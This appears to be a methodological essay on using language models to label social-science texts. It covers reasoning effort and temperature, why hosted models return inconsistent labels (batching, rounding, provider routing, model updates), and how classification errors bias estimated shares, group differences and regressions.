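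Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested how reasoning effort affects accuracy. In March and April 2026 they sent about 703,000 requests to GPT 5.4, its smaller version GPT 5.4-nano, and two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba. The texts were messages and statements from economic experiments. In one task, the model decided whether a player in a public goods game was making a promise. In the other two, it judged how many steps of strategic reasoning a player had used, one for a voting game and the other for coordination games. The reference labels came from pairs of human coders, and the analysis included only texts on which both coders agreed.

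The effect of reasoning depended on the prompt. The figures below show how GPT 5.4's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when reasoning went from off to high.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategy, voting game | Strategy, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line category descriptions | +9.5 | −11.5 | +19.7 |
| Full human codebook | −1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |

All three changes with the short prompt were statistically significant, but none with the full codebook were. A detailed codebook therefore makes the effort level much less important for a strong model, although the other three models still gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on the promise task with the full codebook. This evidence comes from three tasks with unusually well-defined categories. Çelebi and Penczynski note that codebooks elsewhere in the social sciences are often sparser. The effort level could matter a good deal there, as it did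 with the short prompts.

Their tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether more reasoning makes repeated labels agree more often. They also don't show that an effort level means the same thing on two models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 at the same level. The default level for Opus 5.5 is also one step lower, so a script that doesn't set the effort level is affected by both changes.

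### What remains of the advice to set temperature to 0

Alizadeh and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0 for labelling, advice that became common when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual models. It still works for open-weight models run on a researcher's own machine and for commercial models that accept the setting. On commercial models that don't accept it, a script written for an older model can have one of three outcomes.

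- The request fails. This is inconvenient but harmless, because the researcher notices. It happened to users of the coding tool Cursor, which went on sending a temperature to Claude Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor confirmed that this was a bug in its own software.
- The host drops the setting and returns labels. A second researcher who trusts the reported temperature of 0 and finds different labels may look for a mistake that nobody made.
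- The model accepts the setting only after the researcher turns off reasoning. The labels then come from a different configuration, which may be more or less accurate.

The third outcome can surprise someone who only updates a model name. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, GPT-5.2 defaults to an effort of "none" and accepts temperature and top-p. GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to "medium". A request that sets temperature but not effort is therefore accepted by GPT-5.2 but goes against OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6.1 Terra.

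Software that passes requests from the researcher to the vendor can also mishandle sampling settings. LiteLLM, for example, recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5", so it didn't handle the settings for GPT-6 Astra correctly until its developers released a new version.

Turning off reasoning on a smaller commercial model may be a reasonable compromise for a researcher who needs repeatable labels. GPT 5.4 lost no measurable accuracy without reasoning when it had a full codebook, but GPT 5.4-nano lost 6.5 points on the promise task. The researcher would need to check on a validation sample for their own task whether the smaller GPT-6 models behave more like GPT 5.4 or GPT 5.4-nano. Even at temperature 0, a vendor's hardware and software can cause its servers to return different answers to the same prompt.

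### Whether greedy decoding hides uncertainty

Critics of greedy decoding object that it makes a doubtful label look certain. A text on which "positive" has a probability of 0.51 is labelled positive in every run, just like a text at 0.99, and the perfect agreement between runs looks like reliability. This can influence a study's design. Alizadeh and colleagues had found high agreement at a temperature of 0.2, so in later experiments they set it to 0 and saw no need to run each model twice.

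Pangakis and Wolken provide evidence that the variation that greedy decoding hides is useful. They had GPT-4 label every text at least five times at a temperature of 0.7, and recorded how often it returned its most common label for each text. About 85% of texts got the same label every time, and accuracy on these was 19.4% higher than on the rest. The other 15% are good candidates for human review, and greedy decoding would not have identified them.

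Repeated draws miss some uncertain texts, however. If a text's two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, five draws at a temperature of 0.7 will all match, and so miss the uncertainty, about 11% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, this happens more than half the time. A consistency score therefore means little unless the study reports the temperature. Pangakis and Wolken also warn that disagreement between runs can come from poor performance, real ambiguity in the text or the temperature setting. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, and a consistency score won't detect it.

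Defenders of greedy decoding can reply that a researcher could take the final labels from one greedy run and identify the doubtful ones separately, using repeated draws on some or all of the texts, or token probabilities where the vendor provides them. The objection also does not support a single run at a high temperature, because such a run adds random mistakes that nobody can locate with only one label per text.

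The reply works for finding doubtful texts, but it doesn't remove the effect on shares. If the borderline texts mostly lean toward one category, as in the mixed set, greedy labels will still overstate that category's share, even when the researcher knows which texts were borderline.

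## Whether the same request can be made to return the same label

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a model that computes the same scores for a text each time must return the same label. Commercial services often return different labels. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments with eight models and five providers' interfaces, all at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed. Models accessed through an interface reproduced their own output only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on local machines.

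Two outputs can differ in wording and still contain the same label, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for annotation. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) measures agreement on both the raw output and the answer extracted from it. The extracted answers also changed, with accuracy varying by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to remove randomness.

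### How rounding changes a label

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first result is rounded back to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different results, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

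A model's score for a token is a sum of thousands of terms, most of which come from earlier sums. Changing the order of the additions can change the score. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes changes in the order to batching, which means processing several requests together. The order is often said to change because graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but the lab found that a model's calculations usually contain no such step.

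A server processes requests from many users in batches because this is faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits long sums into blocks, and that the split depends on the size of the batch. A researcher who sends the hospital statement at noon and again at midnight may get slightly different scores because fewer people use the service at midnight, which makes the batches smaller. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lab's warning that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

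Small differences in the scores matter only when two labels are almost tied. How close they have to be depends on the numerical precision. Many systems use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, its values increase in steps of 0.0625, so scores of 12.52 for "negative" and 12.49 for "other" would both round to 12.5. Two labels whose scores are one step apart have probabilities of about 0.516 and 0.484, while a label with a probability of 0.9 leads by about 35 steps. In a 32-bit format, the steps in this range are only about a millionth. But errors can build up through the model's layers, so the final scores may move by more than one step.

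Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured the effect on models that return a label in a single pass. They trained 180 small classifiers on film reviews, news topics and expressions of emotion, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Repeating a run with an identical set-up gave exactly the same scores. Changing only the batch size changed no labels at 32-bit precision. In bfloat16 it changed some labels, mostly where the top two were nearly tied, and shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels.

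Padding had a larger effect than batch size. When texts in a batch differ in length, the software fills up the shorter ones with blank tokens. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, this moved the real words to later positions, and the label changed in about one in five comparisons. These labels changed because the input changed, not because of rounding. No labels changed with the newer Qwen3, which represents positions differently. The percentages come from small models trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to how often a large commercial model changes its labels.

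### Why long answers diverge more often

Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs, because each token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. According to the newsletter The Signal, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Although they had turned sampling off, they received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

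If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping, a one-token label would almost never change, but 39% of answers with 5,000 tokens of reasoning would contain at least one flip. A flip may only replace a phrase with a synonym, or it may lead to reasoning that treats "at last" in the hospital statement as a reproach, and so to a different label.

Two researchers who download the same model can get different results if they use different types of GPU, numbers of GPUs or batch sizes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model, with greedy decoding in bfloat16. Changing these three settings moved its accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens.

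### Models with many experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router scores sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, just as it can with two labels, and the token then goes through different parameters. *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a post on tianpan.co, a developer's blog, describes the effect of batch size as small in ordinary models but potentially larger in mixtures of experts, because a single routing change can alter the rest of the answer.

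Some systems also limit how many tokens in a batch each expert can process. In Vincent Schmalbach's example, a prompt is sent to expert 12 when it runs alone, but that expert may be full when many other tokens in the batch are sent there too. The system then skips that expert for the tokens that don't fit, sends them to another expert or uses some other fallback. In experiments with the Switch Transformer, an early model of this type, this usually affected fewer than 1% of tokens once training had balanced the load well. Other systems have no such limit. Where a limit applies, the label can depend on the content of other people's requests, and more precise arithmetic would not prevent this.

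### Servers that repeat themselves

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that they add in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 requests then returned the same answer, though more slowly, according to a thread about the analysis on OpenAI's forum. LMSYS built the method into SGLang, an open program for running language models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore get repeatable answers if they accept slower processing.

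Users of a closed model depend on the vendor for repeatable labels. OpenAI promises only that outputs "will mostly be identical", even if the seed, the settings and the system fingerprint all match, according to tianpan.co.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to express how much randomness remains at a nominal temperature of 0. In a pilot, they sent 200 questions to GPT-4.1-nano on Microsoft's cloud at temperature 0. They also ran SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on the same questions at temperatures from 0 to 1, with 32 answers per question at each temperature. At 0, the open model's 32 answers to each question were identical. The background temperature is the temperature at which the open model's answers vary as much as the commercial model's do at 0.

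The comparison with temperature is only approximate for labels. At a temperature of 0.2, a text whose two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the less likely one 12% of the time. Rounding would usually not change that text's label, and would flip only texts much closer to a tie. A single background temperature can therefore describe how much a service varies overall, but it doesn't identify which texts are likely to change labels.

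### A million classifications of manifesto sentences

Higton and colleagues ran the most direct test of the problem for social scientists. They took sentences from British party manifestos and had models classify each one for ideology 100 times. They used eight models and 33 hosts through OpenRouter and ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for a total of about a million classifications.

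Through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible at a temperature of 0.

The standard is strict because a sentence fails if even one of its 100 draws returns a different label. If every sentence returned its usual label 98.7% of the time, only about 27% of sentences would keep the same label across 100 draws, yet two runs would still agree on about 97% of labels. The share of stable sentences would be almost the same if 26% never changed and each of the others split 60 to 40 between two labels, but two runs would then agree on only 64%. To judge the damage to a study, a researcher needs the agreement between runs as well as the share of perfectly stable sentences.

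For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within hosts, so always using the same host would leave most of it in place. The variation within a host could come from changing batch sizes or from running the same model on several kinds of hardware.

### What happens between the researcher and the host

A routing service decides which host receives each request. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* and its accompanying routing guide, the service by default weights each host by the inverse square of its price. If three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens and all are working normally, they receive about 73%, 18% and 8% of requests. A host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds loses its priority, so each host's share of requests can change during a run.

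If a researcher labels party A's statements on Monday and party B's on Tuesday, and the cheapest host goes down on Monday night, Tuesday's requests go to a different host. A difference in how the two hosts label statements can then be mistaken for a difference between the parties. Sending the statements in random order would spread the effect of the switch over both parties.

Hosts also support different settings. OpenRouter's "require_parameters" option limits a request to hosts that support every setting in it, but it is off by default. A request with a temperature of 0 can therefore reach a host that ignores the temperature and samples at its own default. Suppose the most expensive of the three hosts does this, sampling at a temperature of 1, and labels the hospital statement "other" 40% of the time, while the other two always label it "negative". About 3% of all requests for that statement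 would return "other", even though the researcher's code set the temperature to 0 in every request.

The hosts may also quantize the parameters differently. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes the scores. OpenRouter lets users filter hosts by quantization level. Kasa and colleagues also cite a test in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by several percentage points, and by 16.6 points in the most extreme case.

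The same open-weight model can score differently on different hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics competition on several hosts. The scores differed noticeably even though each was an average of 32 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. The gaps could be smaller in a labelling task, because small differences can build up more over long mathematical reasoning than in a one-word label.

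*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, in the last quarter of 2025. Of 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Hosts of the same model differed in how much text they accepted, which interfaces and settings they supported and how they reported errors. A host with a lower limit on text length might reject long speeches that another would label. Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts were running exactly the same parameters. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which gains from showing that the choice of host matters.

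OpenRouter can switch to another model if the user supplies a list of alternatives. By default, it does so after any error, including when a text is too long or a moderation filter flags it. In a study of hostile campaigning, the most hostile statements could therefore go to a different model from the rest. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a researcher who saves this field can find the affected texts.

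### Updates and withdrawn versions

A vendor can change a model while a study is under way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe two experiments by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) on variation within a single model. One repeated the same labelling tasks with the same model over several months. The other repeated a task many times and averaged the output. Both showed substantial variation, which affected estimates and statistical significance.

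A difference between January's labels and March's could come from an update or from ordinary variation between runs. Researchers can separate the two by running the task several times in each month. If the January runs resemble each other and differ from the March runs, something has changed at the vendor or the host. Researchers have to do all the January runs while the January version is still available.

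Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also compared models with crowd workers over repeated rounds. The language models varied more than the people did, except for a copy of Meta's Llama run on a local machine, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise this comparison for setting several models against a single pool of workers. They ask whether people would have looked as steady if three new research assistants had done the coding each month.

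The objection weakens the claim that human coding is more stable than coding by models, but not the finding that the same commercial model gave different results over time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also point out that the Llama result suggests a problem with proprietary models more than with language models in general. Higton and colleagues' study qualifies that reading, because the open-weight models they used through OpenRouter also varied.

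Coqueret and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then examined how variation in the labels affected regressions that used them. If a filing's label changes from positive to negative between runs, the regression coefficient can change too, even if the researcher changes nothing. They also propose a standard for reporting how researchers obtained the labels.

### What running a model locally solves

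A researcher who runs an open-weight model controls most of the causes described above. The table compares this with using a closed model or an open-weight model served by one chosen host.

| Source of variation | Closed model from its vendor | Open-weight model on one outside host | Open-weight model on own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and other users' requests | Outside the researcher's control | Outside the researcher's control | Controlled |
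| Hardware and software | Outside the researcher's control | Outside the researcher's control | Controlled while the machine stays the same |
| Numerical precision | Set by the vendor | Selectable if the host discloses it | Controlled |
| Model version | Available until the vendor withdraws it | Available elsewhere if the host drops it | Kept as long as the files last |
| Temperature and top-p | Unavailable on many current models | Available if the host supports them | Controlled |

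There is strong evidence that a model on a single machine can be made to return the same label for the same request. Higton and colleagues' local labels were identical, and Kasa and colleagues' scores matched to the last bit when nothing in the set-up changed. But *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports a figure of 95.6%, which shows that local models do not always repeat their output. A temperature of 0 is also not enough if the texts arrive in a different order and the software batches them differently, so a careful researcher would fix the order and the batch size too.

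Repeating the labels on someone else's machine is harder. Yuan and colleagues found large differences between GPU configurations, so a second researcher with the same files may get different results, especially from a reasoning model. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits but does the calculations in 32, which keeps much of the memory saving and makes the rounding errors far smaller. A label can still change when two labels are nearly tied, but fewer texts will be close enough.

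The main cost is hardware. The parameters of the Qwen3 model in the Feynman experiment take up about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and twice that at 32 bits. A model of this size needs several data-centre GPUs, which researchers can rent. They also have to install the software and record its version, and processing is slower if they want the same scores at every batch size. A smaller model avoids much of the expense but may be less accurate at difficult labelling tasks.

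A local model is the better choice for a simple category that a small model labels well, because these drawbacks are then modest. On a complex task, the loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in repeatability.

Identical labels across runs on one machine can also hide near-ties between labels that would flip on a different GPU. Running the texts again with a different batch size or precision would expose some of these near-ties. A local model's token probabilities would reveal them without a second run.

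Researchers who use a closed model can still make part of their work exactly repeatable by saving every raw response, as Higton and colleagues recommend. A second researcher can then rerun the label-extraction rule and all of the statistical analysis, and check both for mistakes, even after the vendor withdraws the model.

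## How labelling errors change an estimate

Labels can be perfectly repeatable and still contain mistakes. Whether the mistakes spoil a finding depends on how they are distributed. If a model counting parties' attacks on their opponents wrongly includes as many statements as it misses, the total will still be right. If its error rates are the same for two parties, its labels will usually still show which one attacks its opponents more often.

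### Errors in a share

Suppose a model labels political statements as "attack" or "other". Its sensitivity is the proportion of real attacks that it labels "attack", and its specificity is the proportion of other statements that it labels "other". The "attack" labels consist of the attacks the model finds and the other statements it mistakes for attacks. If π is the true share of attacks, then

observed share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

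Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the example of a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If 10% of people have the disease, 7% of people are true positives and 9% are false positives, so the observed share is 16%. If 25% have it, 17.5% are true positives and 7.5% are false positives, so the observed share is correct even though the test is wrong about 15% of people. The test overstates the share when fewer than 25% of people have the disease and understates it when more than 25% do.

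Language models can make large errors of this kind. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compares human and model labels for the stance of tweets about abortion. People labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. With a neutral prompt, the open-weight model Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way, while Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. Zephyr therefore found at most 41% of the tweets that people had labelled "against". All three models put some of those tweets in the category for no stance.

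When researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the formula for π, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In practice, researchers have to estimate both rates from human labels.

### Errors in a difference between groups

The formula for the observed share can also be written as

observed share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π

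If both rates are the same in two groups, the first term cancels when the researcher subtracts one share from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose 30% of party A's statements and 20% of party B's are attacks, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for each party. The observed shares are 34% and 26%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the researcher needs about three-quarters more statements to detect it with the same reliability. Error rates that are the same for both parties can't create a difference where none exists, and they can reverse one only if sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, which would make the model worse than guessing.

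Unequal error rates can do both. In the next example, two models each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 on party B's statements but make different mistakes on party A's.

| Labels | Sensitivity for A | Specificity for A | Accuracy for A | Share for A | Share for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 87% | 31% | 26% | 5 points |
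| Model B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 86.5% | 37.5% | 26% | 11.5 points |

Model A misses more of party A's attacks, which halves the difference between the parties. Model B wrongly adds more attacks to party A's total, which inflates the difference. Model A is more accurate, so a researcher who chose by accuracy would get the worse estimate. If model A's sensitivity for party A were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the observed shares would be 25% and 26%, and party B would appear to attack more often, even though accuracy for party A would still be 81%.

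The models would also disagree if both parties had a true share of 20%. Model A would estimate 24% for party A and 26% for party B, while model B would estimate 30% and 26%. With 10,000 statements from each party, both false differences would be statistically significant. Collecting more texts would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. Only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

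Error rates do differ between groups in real data. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) reports that models' mistakes in coding interviews varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a similar problem in Perspective, an older toxicity classifier from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective was 92% accurate on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled, but it was more likely to label a harmless comment as toxic if the comment mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. A regression using Perspective's labels showed a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that was not detectable with the human labels.

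### Errors in a regression

Ludwig and colleagues give a general rule for a linear regression in which the label is the outcome:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the error on the same variables

A labelling error is the model's label minus the correct label. When party is the only variable, these errors shift the estimated difference between party A and party B by the average error for party A minus the average error for party B. Model A overstates party A's share by 1 point and party B's by 6, so its estimate is 5 points too low. Model B overstates them by 7.5 and 6 points, so its estimate is 1.5 points too high.

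The average error over all texts can therefore be zero while the coefficient is wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the example of a model that predicts how much people donate. Suppose it overestimates donations by $5 for supporters of one party and underestimates them by $5 for an equal number of supporters of the other. The overall average is correct, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $10.

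Random mistakes affect numerical scores and yes-or-no labels differently. Random noise in a numerical score averages out within each group, so the estimated difference between groups is less precise but still unbiased. A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one direction for any given text. If the text contains an attack, for example, the only possible mistake is to miss it. The group with more attacks has more of them to miss, so the estimated difference shrinks even when the mistakes are random.

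Random errors also weaken relationships when the label is the predictor. Suppose attacks get 50 shares on social media on average and other statements get 30. Of 1,000 statements, 300 are attacks, and the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. It labels 340 statements as attacks, but 70 of them are not, so that group averages about 46 shares. The other group includes 30 attacks and averages about 31. The estimated effect of attacking is therefore about 15 shares instead of 20. If only 50 of the 1,000 statements were attacks, the same model would produce 45 true positives and 95 false positives, and the estimated effect would be only about 6 shares. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the estimate can miss most of a real relationship when the category is rare.

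A consistent error can leave some estimates unchanged. If a model scores every text one point too high, the mean changes but the slope of a regression does not. Fang and colleagues illustrate this by predicting students' performance from simulated scores for how specific their goals are. Systematic error in the scores left the slope essentially unchanged at 0.49, whereas random error flattened it.

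Random labelling error can exaggerate a relationship as well as hide one. Researchers sometimes conclude that it makes their findings conservative, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that this holds for a linear regression with one predictor and not in general. If a regression controls for toxicity using noisy labels, it removes only part of toxicity's influence. The rest can end up in another variable's coefficient and make it too large.

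### Yang and Wang's tests of similar models

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) examined whether researchers can treat models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable. They first compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the ranges were 16% to 38% for MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% for GPQA.

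Two models with similar accuracy can disagree often. If each answers 70% of questions correctly, they could agree on every question or disagree on as many as 60%. Sometimes they disagree because both are wrong in different ways. This happens more often with weak models, so the lower ranges of disagreement are more relevant to a researcher choosing between good models. Two models with 95% accuracy could disagree on at most 10% of questions.

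These tests can't show whether disagreement biases a study, because they have no groups to compare. Yang and Wang therefore simulated a study of whether an antibiotic causes side effects, with 10,000 patients, half of whom received the drug. An annotator read each patient's notes and recorded whether the notes mentioned a side effect. The true coefficient for the drug in a logistic regression was 1.0, which corresponds to side effects in about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones. The shares in the table follow from the error rates Yang and Wang chose.

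| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Side effects, treated | Side effects, untreated | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 (true value) |
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in untreated | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in untreated | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

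The paper reports 93.8%, but its stated error rates imply about 94.7%. Either way, the least accurate annotator's estimate was narrowly the closest to the truth. It was 0.38 too low, while the estimate from the annotator that mostly missed side effects in untreated patients was 0.43 too high. The other accurate annotator made the drug look much safer than it was. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the point, so their simulation shows that such biases are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

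Researchers relabelled the texts of two published studies with eight open-weight models and reran the original analyses. They ran the models on their own hardware with greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences between models.

#### The school essays

The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Teachers in the programme taught linked lessons on science and social studies, and the pupils wrote argumentative essays. Trained people scored each essay's claim, evidence and conclusion. Based on these people's scores, the programme improved the social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44 (effect sizes are usually expressed in standard deviations).

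With the models' scores, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B. All eight estimates were positive and statistically significant, so the finding that the programme helped did not depend on the model, but the highest estimate was 84% larger than the lowest. That difference could matter to a school district comparing this programme with another.

The science essays gave a similar result, with effects ranging from 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 for Gemma-3-27B. Reach Every Reader's *Benefits of the MORE Content Literacy Approach Extend Across Grades* (2021), a summary of the original trial, reports an effect of 0.24 with human scores. Every model's scores thus gave a smaller effect than the human scores did on both kinds of essay. The models may have missed improvements that people noticed, or the human scores may have been too favourable to the programme.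 Under either explanation, the models still disagree with each other, and their estimates of 0.19 and 0.35 can't both be correct.

Random noise could explain some of the shortfall, because it increases the spread of the scores and so reduces an effect measured in standard deviations. If the model scores differed from the human scores only by noise, the effect would shrink in proportion to the correlation between the two. For the social studies essays, gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, and Gemma-3-27B had 0.65. Noise alone would give effects of about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma. But Gemma's estimate was 0.35, the largest of the eight, so the models must also have differed in how they scored the two groups of pupils.

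#### The Russian television news

In the second study, Rozenas and Stukal examined how Russian state television assigns responsibility for economic news. They proposed that it credits Russian politicians when the economy does well and blames foreign governments or global markets when it does badly. Crowd workers labelled news fragments from the country's largest state-owned network. The main estimate was the probability that a good-news fragment attributes the news to Russian officials, minus the same probability for a bad-news fragment. It was about 0.24, which supported the theory.

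Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, produced estimates below zero, which would mean that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news than credited with good news. Labels from other models, including gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, reproduced the original positive and significant result. The estimates for Vladimir Putin, foreign economies and foreign governments also varied widely between models.

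Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the fragments. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of them, the rate expected if each had chosen yes or no by coin toss. Disagreement this high suggests that the models were applying different definitions of attribution rather than occasionally misapplying the same one.

A difference in definition could easily reverse the result. Suppose 50% of good-news fragments and 26% of bad-news ones really attribute responsibility to officials. A model has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for good news and only 0.6 for bad news, because it counts officials who merely comment on a crisis as being blamed for it. The observed shares are then 50% and 53%, so the share for good news goes from 24 points higher than the share for bad news to 3 points lower. Yang and Wang do not report error rates that would show whether this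 happened.

The two studies can't show how often a change of model reverses a finding, and they leave out closed models such as Claude and Gemini. But they show that the effect of the error structure also occurs outside simulations.

### Why accuracy does not predict the bias

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in an estimate of the share of statements that are attacks, false positives and missed attacks offset each other. Per 100 statements by party A, model A misses 6 attacks and wrongly labels 7 other statements as attacks. That makes 13 mistakes, but the estimated share is only 1 percentage point too high. Model B misses 3 and wrongly adds 10.5, which is almost the same number of mistakes, but its estimate is 7.5 points too high. The error in a comparison between two parties is one party's net error minus the other's, and neither can be calculated from overall accuracy.

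High accuracy limits how wrong a difference between two shares can be, even though Camuffo and colleagues write that a model with 95% accuracy can still cause "arbitrary bias". If the true difference is 10 points and accuracy is 95% for each party, the observed difference must lie between 0 and 20 points. With 90% accuracy, it can lie anywhere from −10 to 30. These limits are too wide to help much when the effect under study is small.

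Checking that accuracy is the same in both groups does not solve the problem. Suppose model A keeps its sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 for party A, but has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 for party B. Its accuracy is 87% for both parties, but the observed share of attacks is also 31% for both, so the estimate misses the true difference of 10 points. The researcher would have to compare sensitivity and specificity separately for each party, which requires enough human labels from both.

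A high correlation with human scores doesn't protect an estimate from bias either. A model could score the school essays exactly as the human raters do, except that it marks every essay from the programme down by 0.2 standard deviations. Its scores would still correlate with the human ones at about 0.995, but the estimated effect would fall from 0.44 to about 0.24. Most of the variation in essay scores is between pupils in the same group, so the correlation mainly reflects whether the model ranks those pupils correctly.

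Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, tested whether better performance reduces bias. They had four models, each with up to five prompts, label 2,459 YouTube replies to news videos, and compared the labels with human ones. One question was whether replies to satirical videos were more or less rational than replies to ordinary news. Sixteen combinations of model and prompt labelled rationality with 84% or 85% accuracy, but their estimates of the share of rational replies varied widely.

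The human labels showed no significant correlation between satire and rationality. All the models' labels showed a positive correlation, and for most combinations of model and prompt it differed significantly from the human result. The only exceptions used a prompt based on another study's instructions for crowd workers. One of them, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was only 45% accurate.

Stolwijk and colleagues found no significant relationship between F1 and bias across all the concepts they studied. Within individual concepts, combinations with a higher F1 tended to have more bias, so choosing the best-scoring combination would have moved the estimate further from the human one. This result comes from a single dataset and mostly similar F1 scores, so it doesn't establish that better models are generally more biased. But it is evidence against the common practice of picking the model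 with the highest score and using its labels uncorrected. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that 85% of 48 studies that used older text classifiers between 2013 and 2021 reported performance measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its estimates.

Stolwijk and colleagues also found that the models' mistakes were not independent. All 20 combinations matched the human label on about 20% of the replies. If each were independently right 85% of the time, all 20 would match it on only about 4%. On the remaining replies, the models agreed with each other more than with the human coders.

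### When the correct label is in doubt

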